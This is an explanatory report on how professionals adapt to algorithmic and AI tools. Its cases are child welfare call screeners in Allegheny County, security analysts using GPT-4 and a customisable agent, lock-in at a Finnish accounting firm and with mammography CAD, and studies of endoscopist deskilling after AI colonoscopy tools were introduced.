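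The call screeners could correct the scores because they had heard the call and could open the original records, where the missing history was intact. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A follow-up, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), found that senior screeners consistently screened in more reports than junior and temporary staff who faced similar cases and saw the same scores. Experience therefore affects how people respond to the tool, but screening in more reports does not by itself mean catching more errors.

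The staff compensated for the fault in case after case, apparently without discovering it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have detected it if the screen had displayed the inputs behind each score, but add that this could also have backfired by persuading staff that they no longer needed to open the records. Staff in Allegheny caught errors in individual cases fairly well, but the cause went unnoticed for some time. A screener who corrects a wrong score by reading the file protects that family but does not alert the people who maintain the database.

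GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the staff's decisions had smaller racial disparities than the tool's scores alone would have produced. One worker, for instance, considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that introducing the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. These results are compatible because GroupLens compared the staff's decisions with the tool's scores, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared them with the staff's decisions before the tool was introduced.

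### How agreement with the score became a measure of good work

Data on decisions cannot show why staff follow a score. To find out, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) visited the Allegheny office twice over a fortnight, about five years after the launch, for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. They spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors.

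Most of the staff knew very little about how the tool worked. The county published technical documents but deliberately told its own workers little, in case they manipulated the inputs to get the score they wanted. So the staff tried to work out for themselves how it behaved. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool. Some ran it with one relative left out of the report, ran it again with that person included, and compared the results.

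Staff learned a good deal this way, but some of it was wrong. They believed that more people in a report meant a higher score. More parents or alleged perpetrators did raise the score, but more children lowered it. Staff used these beliefs to judge whether a score was too high. They also used facts that the tool could not take into account. In one case, the tool gave a high score partly because of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child.

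One worker admitted to holding back when entering allegations that might raise a score unfairly. This workaround corrects the tool's output by altering its inputs, and it may have produced a fairer score for that family. But if the county later retrains the model on such records, the county will have no way to tell mild allegations from serious ones that a worker toned down.

Staff also believed that managers were watching how often they overrode the tool. An analytics team discussed override rates at monthly meetings. Nobody knew of a set limit, but some staff felt they had exceeded one in certain months. Several said they sometimes agreed with a high score against their own judgement. A supervisor explained, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". One screener said the score had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers then watched the same person switch from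 screening a case out to screening it in when the score was high, though not high enough to make screening in mandatory.

A screener's job was to judge whether a child was safe, but keeping overrides low now seemed to be part of doing it well. The county had a serious reason for wanting more weight on the score. The tool predicts harmful outcomes over the next two years, and its designers meant it to balance the staff's focus on immediate danger. Some staff accepted this, and one thought decisions had become more consistent. Others thought a two-year forecast was the wrong basis for an urgent decision. One said the county's own involvement raises the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children". If that is right, there is a feedback loop in which the tool partly predicts the behaviour of the agency that uses it.

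The tool also changed in 2018. Its developers added the type of allegation to the model because staff had asked for it, and the model stopped using public welfare records. But staff could choose only from fixed categories of allegation, so most of what they heard on the telephone still did not affect the score.

Later feedback went less well. Staff had to give written reasons to override a mandatory label, partly so that they could report errors. They often heard nothing back, or received a reply explaining why the score was correct. Some gave up, and staff told Kawakami and colleagues that they disagreed with the tool less often than before. A manager who saw only the falling override rate might well conclude that the tool had improved.

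Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, seem to have kept their own standards. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied word-for-word transcripts of case discussions there. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle, as Allegheny staff tended to. When a score conflicted with their view, they attributed the conflict to the tool's old data and lack of context, and they seldom changed the decision. They did not oppose the tool on principle. The tool's greater influence in Allegheny is probably due in part to the need for a supervisor's approval.

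### Security analysts who choose the tasks or write the instructions

Users can adapt more to a language model than to a risk score, because they can decide what to ask it. Researchers studied this early on in security operations centres, where analysts review alerts about possible network intrusions. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts worked for the security company eSentire in Ireland and Canada, according to SC Media UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*.

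The company supplied a general chatbot, and the analysts found their own uses for it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a review of the field, reports that about 31% of the queries concerned understanding or writing computer commands, and 22% concerned writing and editing text. Some analysts became regular users, but 41% of the interactions were one-off conversations. Digitalisation World's *Enhancing cybersecurity with ChatGPT-4* reports that only 4% of requests were for a direct answer. The researchers concluded that analysts wanted evidence for their own decisions.

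That reading is reasonable, but a log of questions doesn't record how analysts use the answers. Suppose an analyst pastes in a suspicious command, asks what it does, reads that it is a routine update and closes the alert. The log would show a request for an explanation, even though the explanation in effect decided the case. The 4% figure may therefore understate the model's influence. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that ran the study, plans to follow up with two years of data and compare the logs with analysts' own accounts.

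Security staff elsewhere describe a similar division of labour. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, a 2026 study of 25 practitioners, found that most of them valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports, but a majority rejected using them to detect and analyse attacks. Over-reliance was a central concern. These are opinions about how the models should be used, and people under pressure may not act on them.

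*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports fourteen months of fieldwork at a university security centre where analysts were able to change the AI tool itself. Two doctoral students worked regular shifts there as analysts. They noticed that most of the time was spent copying details from one system to another, so they built an AI agent to collect the evidence and draft a report. The agent could look things up but not alter the centre's systems. For the last four months, a small group of experienced colleagues could choose to use it.

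For the same kind of alert, some analysts checked every outside address first, while others began by identifying the computer involved. The researchers therefore let each analyst rewrite the system prompt, the agent's standing instructions on which checks to run, when to drop a line of inquiry and how to lay out the report. Analysts kept several named versions and switched between them. In response to feedback, the researchers also added screenshots of every lookup and changed the report's standard layout.

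Both the analysts and the agent adapted. The analysts reused the agent's output in the final report in more than 90% of cases, though this does not show that the output was correct. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time on each alert, but that estimate relies on analysts' recollection of how long the work took by hand. Banstola and colleagues were also assessing a tool they had built.

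The researchers found that the more analysts shaped the agent, the more comfortable they became with trusting it. The agent may have deserved more trust once it followed a good analyst's routine. People may also trust something because they helped to make it, and those who liked the agent from the start may have put more effort into customising it. Volunteers' records cannot separate these explanations. The difference matters for safety because the extra trust is a good sign only under the first explanation. Few workplaces will have two researchers available for over a year to fit the agent to its users.

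### Which changes leave a usable record

Developers trying to improve a tool usually work from stored data rather than months of observation. The table shows what that data would probably contain for some of the changes researchers saw.

| What people did | Kind of change | Likely record | What a developer would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security analyst rewrote the agent's instructions | Workaround | Each version of the prompt, with the reports it produced | Whether the reports were right |
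| A supervisor overrode a mandatory screen-in | Workaround | The decision and a written reason | Cases where staff wanted to override but did not |
| A call screener held back an allegation | Workaround | An ordinary, complete form | That anyone had adjusted the input |
| A breast radiologist dismissed a mark at a glance | Habit | A click that opened the AI result | How little attention the mark received |
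| A nurse persuaded a doctor to act on a warning | Habit | A warning, followed by treatment | The nurse's part in it |
| Hotline staff avoided overriding too often | Changed standard | A lower override rate | That agreement had become a goal in itself |

Workarounds leave the most useful record if the tool has a place to enter them and somebody reads the entries. The security centre met both conditions, since new instructions in the prompts took effect at once and the researchers studied the logs. Allegheny had a text box for reasons, but staff who doubted that anyone would act on their reasons had little incentive to write good ones.

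Habits tend to look like normal use. All the Urbanside radiologists clicked to open the AI results, so counting clicks would have made the three departments appear to use their tools equally. A developer could learn more by recording the doctor's judgement before and after the AI result appears, although this would add work to cases that doctors spend less than three minutes on.

A changed standard is the hardest to detect because it alters the figures managers would use to look for it. Override rates are already ambiguous, and they fall further when staff are afraid to disagree. To find out why a rate has fallen, someone has to ask the staff or compare their decisions with a benchmark that does not depend on the tool.

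De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the faulty scores only because Allegheny's records included the score each worker had seen. The researchers could recalculate the correct scores but could not recreate the wrong ones. An organisation that stores only the latest version of a score cannot check how its staff responded to a mistake in an earlier one.

### What surveys of professionals can measure

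*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a June 2026 survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The article does not give the number of people surveyed, how they were chosen or the wording of the question, so the figures are best read as a sign that the concern is common.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure fear of deskilling rather than actual loss of skill, because people can worry about a tool they hardly use. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 23 British clinicians about software that interprets electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Most did not trust the existing software, and several said their teachers had told them to ignore it. Many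 also worried that AI would deskill doctors. Their fears were largely about better future tools and junior colleagues who would grow up with them, so the interviews could not have detected a loss of skill that had already happened.

People can also make the opposite mistake and not notice that their skills have faded, particularly if the tool is always on and nothing tests them. The Allegheny screener who denied ever changing a recommendation because of the score was wrong about a decision made within the same visit, and a gradual decline over several years is surely harder to notice. A confident doctor may have lost more skill than one whose anxiety about losing it leads them to practise without the tool.

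Researchers have to observe people working without the tool to measure loss of skill, as they have done with doctors who perform colonoscopies and accountants who lost their automated system. A hospital could survey staff to find out who would welcome regular practice without AI, but it would have to test them to learn who needs it.

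## Case studies of workflows that became hard to undo

An organisation can come to depend on a tool without anyone deciding that it should, as two well-documented cases show. A Finnish accounting firm removed software that worked well and discovered that its staff could no longer do the job by hand. American breast-screening clinics kept using software for years after large studies had found little benefit from it.

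### How lock-in forms

Workflow lock-in usually builds up through small decisions, each of which makes sense at the time.

1. Users change their procedures. They drop checks that the tool seems to cover and start from its output.
2. Managers change staffing and training. They give the hours saved to other work, and train new people for the job as it is now done.
3. Payment and contracts start to assume the tool. An insurer pays a fee for its use, or a firm sets its prices as if the work will always be quick.
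4. Unaided skill fades, and newer staff never acquire it.
5. Removal becomes expensive. The organisation has to retrain people, find the lost hours and put up with more mistakes in the meantime.

The last step can keep a poor tool in place. Suppose a tool costs a hospital $50,000 a year more than it is worth. In the first month, the hospital could stop using it at almost no cost. Five years later, retraining and rehiring might cost $300,000, and the hospital would need six years to recoup that. A manager with an annual budget could easily decide to keep the tool, even knowing that it is poor.

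Lock-in can happen without all five steps. The accounting firm's problem was mainly lost skill. The clinics showed little sign of lost skill but had strong financial and legal reasons to keep their software.

### The accounting firm that removed its software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied a company of almost 1,000 people, which they call AccComp, in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). Its services include bookkeeping for other businesses. Part of that work is depreciation, which means spreading the cost of a building or machine over the years of its use. In Finland, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from that on its tax return, and accountants have to track the difference. If they neglect this for several years, they may struggle to trace where the mismatch began.

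AccComp used a specialised program for this. An accountant entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The program calculated the figures for the accounts and the tax return, filled in a copy of the official tax form and supplied answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask. It was conventional automation, not machine learning; Lenharo calls it a "non-AI" system. AccComp used it for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years, from 2008 to 2015, according to the 2023 paper.

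Medical AI devices are seldom retrained, but the maker of the program that AccComp's accountants used updated it whenever tax law changed and acted on customers' feedback. Because the updates were good, the accountants had less reason to keep up with the law themselves. One recalled losing interest during training sessions because the new rules would be in the software anyway. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations. They sent its reports to the tax agency without checking them, and one pasted its suggested answers straight into replies to officials. AccComp had made one employee responsible for keeping everyone's knowledge current, but it neither required the others to attend outside training nor tested their knowledge.

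In 2015, managers replaced the program to get a single standard system across the company. They had no complaint about how the old program worked. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so accountants had to do much of the work in Excel. The employee responsible for everyone's knowledge was unhappy with the decision and soon left.

Before the change, the accountants asked for certain features in the new system, but they could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything the old one did. The company left out one function as a "luxury feature", but that function had allocated the differences between the two kinds of depreciation. Nobody took over this task by hand, and some months later the tax agency and AccComp's clients began asking why balance sheets did not match. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain figures in a tax report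 came from, the accountant said they came from the old program's report.

One accountant had forgotten how to do the work manually, which is deskilling. Another had not handled fixed assets before the program arrived and had never learned the manual method, which is never-skilling.

To recover, AccComp first had to hire consultants from the company whose product it had just dropped. They traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports, which spared the firm from penalties. The accountants looked up old client records in an offline copy of the program and rebuilt some of its logic in Excel. They also studied tax law, worked through example cases together and wrote manuals, and managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the removal, skills were clearly improving. The company then tried to automate some of the repetitive work again.

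Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the decline with two feedback loops. In the first, people who rely on a tool stop paying attention to the task, lose skill and find the task harder, which makes them rely on the tool more. In the second, the tool improves results, so managers see no need to enforce training, and staff pay even less attention. Neither loop causes a visible problem while the tool works. The supplier also gains bargaining power because its customer can no longer do the work alone.

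The evidence for this explanation comes mostly from people's memories. The study included 25 interviews, but only four of the employees interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and nobody had tested those four before or after it. Some of the disruption would have happened anyway, because even a fully skilled accountant works more slowly in Excel. Lost skill explains the disruption less well than it explains why nobody noticed that an essential step was missing.

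The accountants pleaded to get the automation back, while managers felt accountants should have the knowledge themselves. The accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and thought complacency had left the team unprepared, according to Rinta-Kahila (2024).

### The mammography software that stayed

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether they need follow-up. The older products used machine learning to classify image features that engineers had designed by hand, as *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* explains, so they were closer to today's medical AI than AccComp's program was.

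The FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998. By 2002, Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, was paying a separate fee for it. The fee rose from $17.14 in 2002 to $19.13 in 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). Use among women aged 67 to 89 rose from 3.6% to 60.5% between 2001 and 2006, HealthDay reports. By 2008, radiologists were using CAD on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

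The promising early studies had tested CAD on selected sets of mammograms. Researchers in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of screening registries, studied ordinary practice, first at 43 clinics from 1998 to 2002. Seven of these clinics introduced CAD in that period. At those seven, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. Cancer detection barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The share of cancers that radiologists caught rose from 80.4% to 84%, but this could be due to chance because only 156 of the mammograms read with CAD came from women with cancer.

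A much larger comparison in 2015 covered 625,625 digital mammograms. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, a difference that chance could again explain. They cleared almost the same share of healthy women either way. With CAD, they found more ductal carcinoma in situ, a very early cancer confined to the milk ducts, but doctors disagree about how much women gain from finding it through screening. The study was not a randomised trial, and clinics may have used CAD on more difficult cases, but a large benefit would probably still have shown up.

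In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the 2015 results, Fenton called on Congress to end the payments. Clinics kept using CAD. A survey led by the radiologist John Keen found it at 91.4% of digital mammography facilities in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016, Radiology Business reports. The survey used a random sample of 400 of about 8,500 facilities, according to HospiMedica's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017).

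### Payment, habit and legal caution

Payment explains CAD's rapid spread better than its persistence. Use grew rapidly once Medicare was paying for it, but clinics were still using it in 2015, when the fee had fallen to about $7. They may still have had a financial motive. A clinic that already owned the software probably spent very little to run it on one more mammogram, so even $7 could be worth having, and many private insurers paid more than $20. In total, CAD cost the United States over $400 million a year.

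A later change in billing is a better test of why clinics kept using CAD. In 2017, Medicare folded its separate fee for CAD into the general mammography fee, though UCLA Health describes Medicare as having stopped paying for CAD in 2018. According to guidance from HHS, the US health department, the mammography codes covered the scan "including CAD when performed", so a clinic would get the same payment whether or not it ran the software. Kaiser Permanente's *Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) for Mammography*, a payment policy for its Washington State plan, refused separate payment for CAD before 2017, then accepted CAD because the mammography code included it. If clinics dropped CAD once the extra fee had gone, the money had probably kept it in use; if they carried on, habit or legal caution would be a more likely reason. Keen's last survey was too early to show which happened.

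The habit of using CAD included a sincere belief in it. Keen and colleagues suggested that radiologists valued CAD for finding microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer, and that some did not know about the consortium's results or did not accept them. Their own experience would not have corrected them, because a fall in detection of two percentage points would show up only in pooled data. About five in every 1,000 mammograms in the 2015 study came from women with cancer, so a radiologist who reads 2,000 a year would see about ten cancers, and such a fall would mean one more missed cancer every five years.

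Mezrich and Siegel (2013), in *Legal Ramifications of Computer Aided Detection in Mammography*, surveyed readers of two radiology websites and received 45 responses. Of those who answered, 79.5% considered CAD part of the standard of care, so a radiologist who stopped using it might fear blame for a missed cancer. But 82.2% worried that stored CAD marks could lead to more lawsuits or greater liability, and 71.1% rarely or never kept them. The sample was too small and self-selected to show how common these views were. If they were common, radiologists had a reason to run the software and discard its output, which would leave their clinics without the records needed to check how well it worked.

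The alternative to CAD, double reading by two radiologists of the same mammogram, had also become scarcer. Health Imaging reports that it declined sharply in the United States as CAD spread, and that three times as many radiologists used CAD as double reading, even though they thought double reading was better at finding cancer. A clinic that gave up CAD would often be left with a single reader unless it could pay for another radiologist. A large British trial had found that one reader with CAD performed about as well as two readers. CAD may therefore have been a reasonable substitute for a second radiologist and still have added little for clinics that had only one to begin with.

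There is little sign that lost skill kept CAD in place. In the 2015 study, 107 of the radiologists read some mammograms with CAD and others without it. They caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. The researchers urged caution about this comparison, but it gives no reason to think that these radiologists needed the software, so clinics could probably have removed it without a crisis like AccComp's.

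### When it is safe to let a skill lapse

Dependence on a tool can be a sensible division of labour. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of automatic gearboxes, which have left many drivers unable to change gear by hand. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning something more useful. The researchers see a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand.

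One argument for letting some skills go comes from surgery. The surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that younger colleagues, trained in keyhole and robotic operations, would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that he thinks the fear faded over the next 15 to 20 years, as surgeons became able to handle many complications without open surgery. Chehade added that people had to work towards such solutions.

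This is a good argument, but it relies on hindsight. During those years, hospitals presumably still had older surgeons who could open an abdomen, and the claim covers "many complications", not all of them. A keyhole surgeon also still sees the tissue and decides where to cut, whereas a doctor who leaves a diagnosis to software may get no practice in diagnosing.

One way to weigh the choice is to compare the yearly cost of keeping a skill, *c*, with the loss that keeping it would prevent. If *p* is the chance in a given year that people will need the skill, and *L* is the extra harm if they no longer have it, letting the skill lapse makes sense when

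*c* > *p* × *L*

Suppose refresher training costs a firm $20,000 a year, there is a 10% chance each year that it will lose its software, and unprepared staff would then cost it $150,000. The expected loss is $15,000 a year, so the firm can reasonably skip the training. In intensive care, the loss could include a patient's death, so the same 10% chance would justify a great deal of practice. People are likely to underestimate the chance of losing a reliable tool because they see no reminders that it could fail or disappear.

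A fallback reduces *L* only if it is available in time and does not depend on the same tool. AccComp's consultants met both conditions, because they did not rely on the tool and a tax report can usually wait a few weeks for correction. A nurse whose sepsis alert is down cannot wait that long. Hospitals could have some staff keep practising without the alert, as pilots do with manual flying, or keep a simpler method ready. Hospitals also need to know what the tool does before they remove it, whereas AccComp removed its tool without knowing this.

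Someone also has to be able to recognise a wrong result while the tool is still running. Even before the software disappeared, AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for reports they could not properly check. The program seems to have been right nearly all the time, so this did little harm, but they would have struggled to catch a mistake. The firm could have avoided this problem by keeping a few people who understood the calculations and having them sign the reports.

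Hospitals now face the same choice with AI. Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, said at the same conference as Chehade that "when the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", and asked which skills clinicians need to retain. This discomfort suggests that switching a tool off has already become difficult, though it is not evidence of lost skill.

Rinta-Kahila told Lenharo that AI is taking over basic tasks that people used to do early in their careers, and that future programmers may not understand the foundations of coding well. AccComp could buy help because another company still employed people who understood depreciation. But if a whole profession trains with the same kind of tool, a firm in AccComp's position may not find anyone to hire who has the skills it lost.

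## Clinicians' unaided performance before and after AI was introduced

Nobody tested AccComp's accountants before their software arrived, so the evidence that they lost skill depends on memory. Colonoscopy allows a better test, because clinics can record what each doctor finds. An endoscopist passes a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools now analyse the video live and mark possible growths on the screen.

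The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate:

adenoma detection rate = examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma ÷ all examinations

Patients of doctors with higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. But nobody knows how many adenomas the patients had, so a fall in the detection rate after AI is introduced is a sign of worse performance only if the patients before and after are similar.

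### Detection at four Polish centres

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared detection without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after they introduced an AI tool. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

Unaided examinations continued after the tool arrived because the centres had joined a randomised trial. The AI processor switched on or off automatically according to the date of the examination, so doctors did not choose when to use it. The researchers left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the tool arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

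Before AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, with the tool off, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would vary by chance, is

√(0.284 × 0.716 ÷ 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 ÷ 648) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points

The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Chance alone would rarely produce the observed fall, but the true fall could be small or more than a third of the original rate.

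| Centre | Before AI | After AI, tool off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |
| All | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) | −6.0 |

Detection fell at every centre, but only the fall at Centre 3 was statistically significant on its own. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The overall result therefore depends heavily on a few doctors.

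With the tool on, the doctors found an adenoma in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%). That is about three points higher than their rate on days without the tool and about three points lower than their rate in the months before they had it, though chance could explain either difference. Yuichi Mori, the senior author, raised a possible problem with earlier trials in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. If using AI makes doctors worse without it, a trial that compares their performance with and without AI will exaggerate the tool's benefit. The Polish results suggest a benefit only when the comparison is with days without the tool, not with the months before. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this claim about earlier trials is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether the doctors in the comparison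 group had already used AI.

It is unclear whether patients were harmed. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination before AI was introduced (0.062) and after (0.063). They found six cancers before and eight after. So the missing adenomas were probably mostly small, although these numbers are too low to rule out an effect on serious disease.

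### Other explanations for the fall

The second period included more men, which should have raised detection because men have more adenomas, but the patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower after the tool arrived, a slightly larger drop than in the unadjusted figures. They could not adjust for everything, because for more than a third of the patients they did not know why a doctor had ordered the examination. Zhou also points out that they had no withdrawal times, the minutes a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera.

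Season and workload are harder to dismiss as explanations. The examinations before AI took place between September and mid-December, and those after it mostly in winter. The study had no figures for the same months from centres without AI. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tiredness or lack of time could have lowered detection. That would also help explain why detection with AI was no better than the unaided rate before AI was introduced.

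The rise in workload may be partly an artefact. The four centres contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 examinations before AI, and such similar totals would be unlikely if each centre had reported every eligible patient. If they stopped collecting at around 200, these totals understate how busy they were in the first period. Zhou criticises the paper more broadly for not describing in detail how patients entered the study.

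On days when the tool was on, staff might also have booked patients who were more likely to have adenomas, leaving fewer adenomas to find on the other days. Automatic switching prevents a doctor from turning on the tool for a difficult patient, but it does not prevent selective booking by staff who know the schedule. Combining the two kinds of day avoids this problem, because it no longer matters which day a patient came. The doctors found adenomas in 331 of all 1,382 later examinations (24.0%), still 4.5 points below the earlier rate (interval about 0.6 to 8.3). Selective booking can therefore explain only part of the fall.

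Finally, the average endoscopist contributed only about 42 unaided examinations before AI and 34 after, so the standard error for one doctor's change is around 10 points. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist quoted by The Hospitalist, said chance could move one doctor's rate by eight points or more in a sample that small. Pooling the doctors reduces this noise, but the calculation above treats every examination as independent. If a few doctors changed a lot for reasons particular to them, the true range of uncertainty is wider than 1.6 to 10.5 points.

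Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility of regression to the mean, in which a group that did unusually well in one period tends to do less well in the next. This could explain why performance fell most at the centres where it started highest, but it does not easily explain a fall at all four centres unless they all did unusually well in the autumn.

None of these alternatives explains the result on its own, but season, workload and changes in the patients could together explain much of it. Budzyń and two co-authors called their work "hypothesis-generating", which seems right, in a reply to letters including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025).

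### Three years at a Japanese centre

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed endoscopists for much longer in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025). From January 2021 to December 2023, one Japanese centre had an AI tool in half its examination rooms and divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers then paired patients who had a similar estimated chance of going to an AI room, given their recorded characteristics. This left 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI.

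The researchers tracked performance with cumulative-sum analysis, which keeps a running score. In a simple version with a target detection rate of 25%, a doctor gains 0.75 points for each examination in which they find an adenoma and loses 0.25 for each one in which they don't. The score stays near zero if the doctor detects adenomas at the target rate. At 30%, it rises by about five points every 100 examinations, and at 20% it falls by about five. If the doctor's performance changes, the line on a chart of the score bends, showing roughly when the change happened.

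In the rooms without AI, detection did not decline over the three years. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% before the tool arrived improved, while the rate among those below 25% did not change significantly. The researchers selected the stronger group for its high earlier rate, so regression to the mean might have lowered that rate slightly, which makes the group's improvement somewhat reassuring.

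The method could still miss a decline. With a target of 25%, the line for a doctor whose rate fell from 40% to 34% would still rise, but less steeply. Doctors could also have improved over the three years for other reasons, such as practice, which could hide a decline caused by the tool. The study had no group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot separate these effects.

An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls these results the "first robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. It notes that people who developed the tool were on the study team. It contrasts the Japanese results with a decline in the Polish study, which it wrongly describes as occurring "especially among less experienced endoscopists". All the Polish doctors were highly experienced, so experience does not explain why the two studies' results differ.

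### The dispute about missed cancers

In February 2026, a pair of letters raised a different concern about the Japanese data. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors had found significantly more large adenomas and more invasive cancers in the rooms without AI, where the reported cancer rate was more than double that in the rooms with AI. They suggested that the tool draws endoscopists' attention to trivial growths of 1 to 5 mm and away from dangerous ones.

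They also questioned the detection rate itself. A doctor with a high rate has usually inspected the bowel thoroughly, which is probably why high rates go with fewer later cancers. If a tool raises the rate by pointing out tiny adenomas already in view, the doctor may be inspecting no more of the bowel than before. In that case, the higher rate would not bring the usual protection. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of detection methods, reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that these tools reduce bowel cancer or deaths from it.

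Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small. Doctors found 72 high-grade adenomas (those with the most abnormal cells) with AI and 79 without, and 16 cancers with AI and 31 without. Overall detection of advanced growths did not differ significantly, at 4.1% with AI and 4.7% without. The cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and the team thought AI was unlikely to help doctors find growths that large. They thought it more likely that the two groups of patients differed in ways the matching did not capture.

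The percentages in the letters make the contrast look sharper than the counts do. The letters give high-grade adenomas as 3.0% with AI and 4.6% without, but 72 and 79 cases among 2,356 patients each would be 3.1% and 3.4%. The published figures fit only if they are shares of the growths found, and a tool that finds many extra small growths lowers the share that are dangerous. The difference in high-grade adenomas largely disappears when cases are counted per patient. The difference in cancers remains. If each cancer was in a different patient, a split of 16 to 31 between equal groups would arise by chance about one time in 25. This is weaker evidence than the published probability of one in 1,000, but it is enough to justify checking for the difference elsewhere.

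If the team is right that more patients with cancer went to the rooms without AI, the matching did not make the groups alike, and comparisons of adenoma detection between the rooms are less trustworthy too. This problem affects the trend over time within the unaided rooms less, provided patients were sorted in much the same way throughout the three years.

### Detection after Norwegian clinics removed the tool

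*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how endoscopists perform after AI is taken away. Mori also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

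Among the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after removal. Neither group's share after removal differed significantly from its share before AI. For the experienced doctors, a rough interval for that change runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about three, so a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely on this measure.

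The Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 mm, so it could have missed a decline like the one in Poland if the Polish doctors had mainly stopped finding tiny adenomas. An average over about 170 examinations per experienced doctor could also hide a dip in the first weeks after the AI was removed. Some of the less experienced doctors contributed very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

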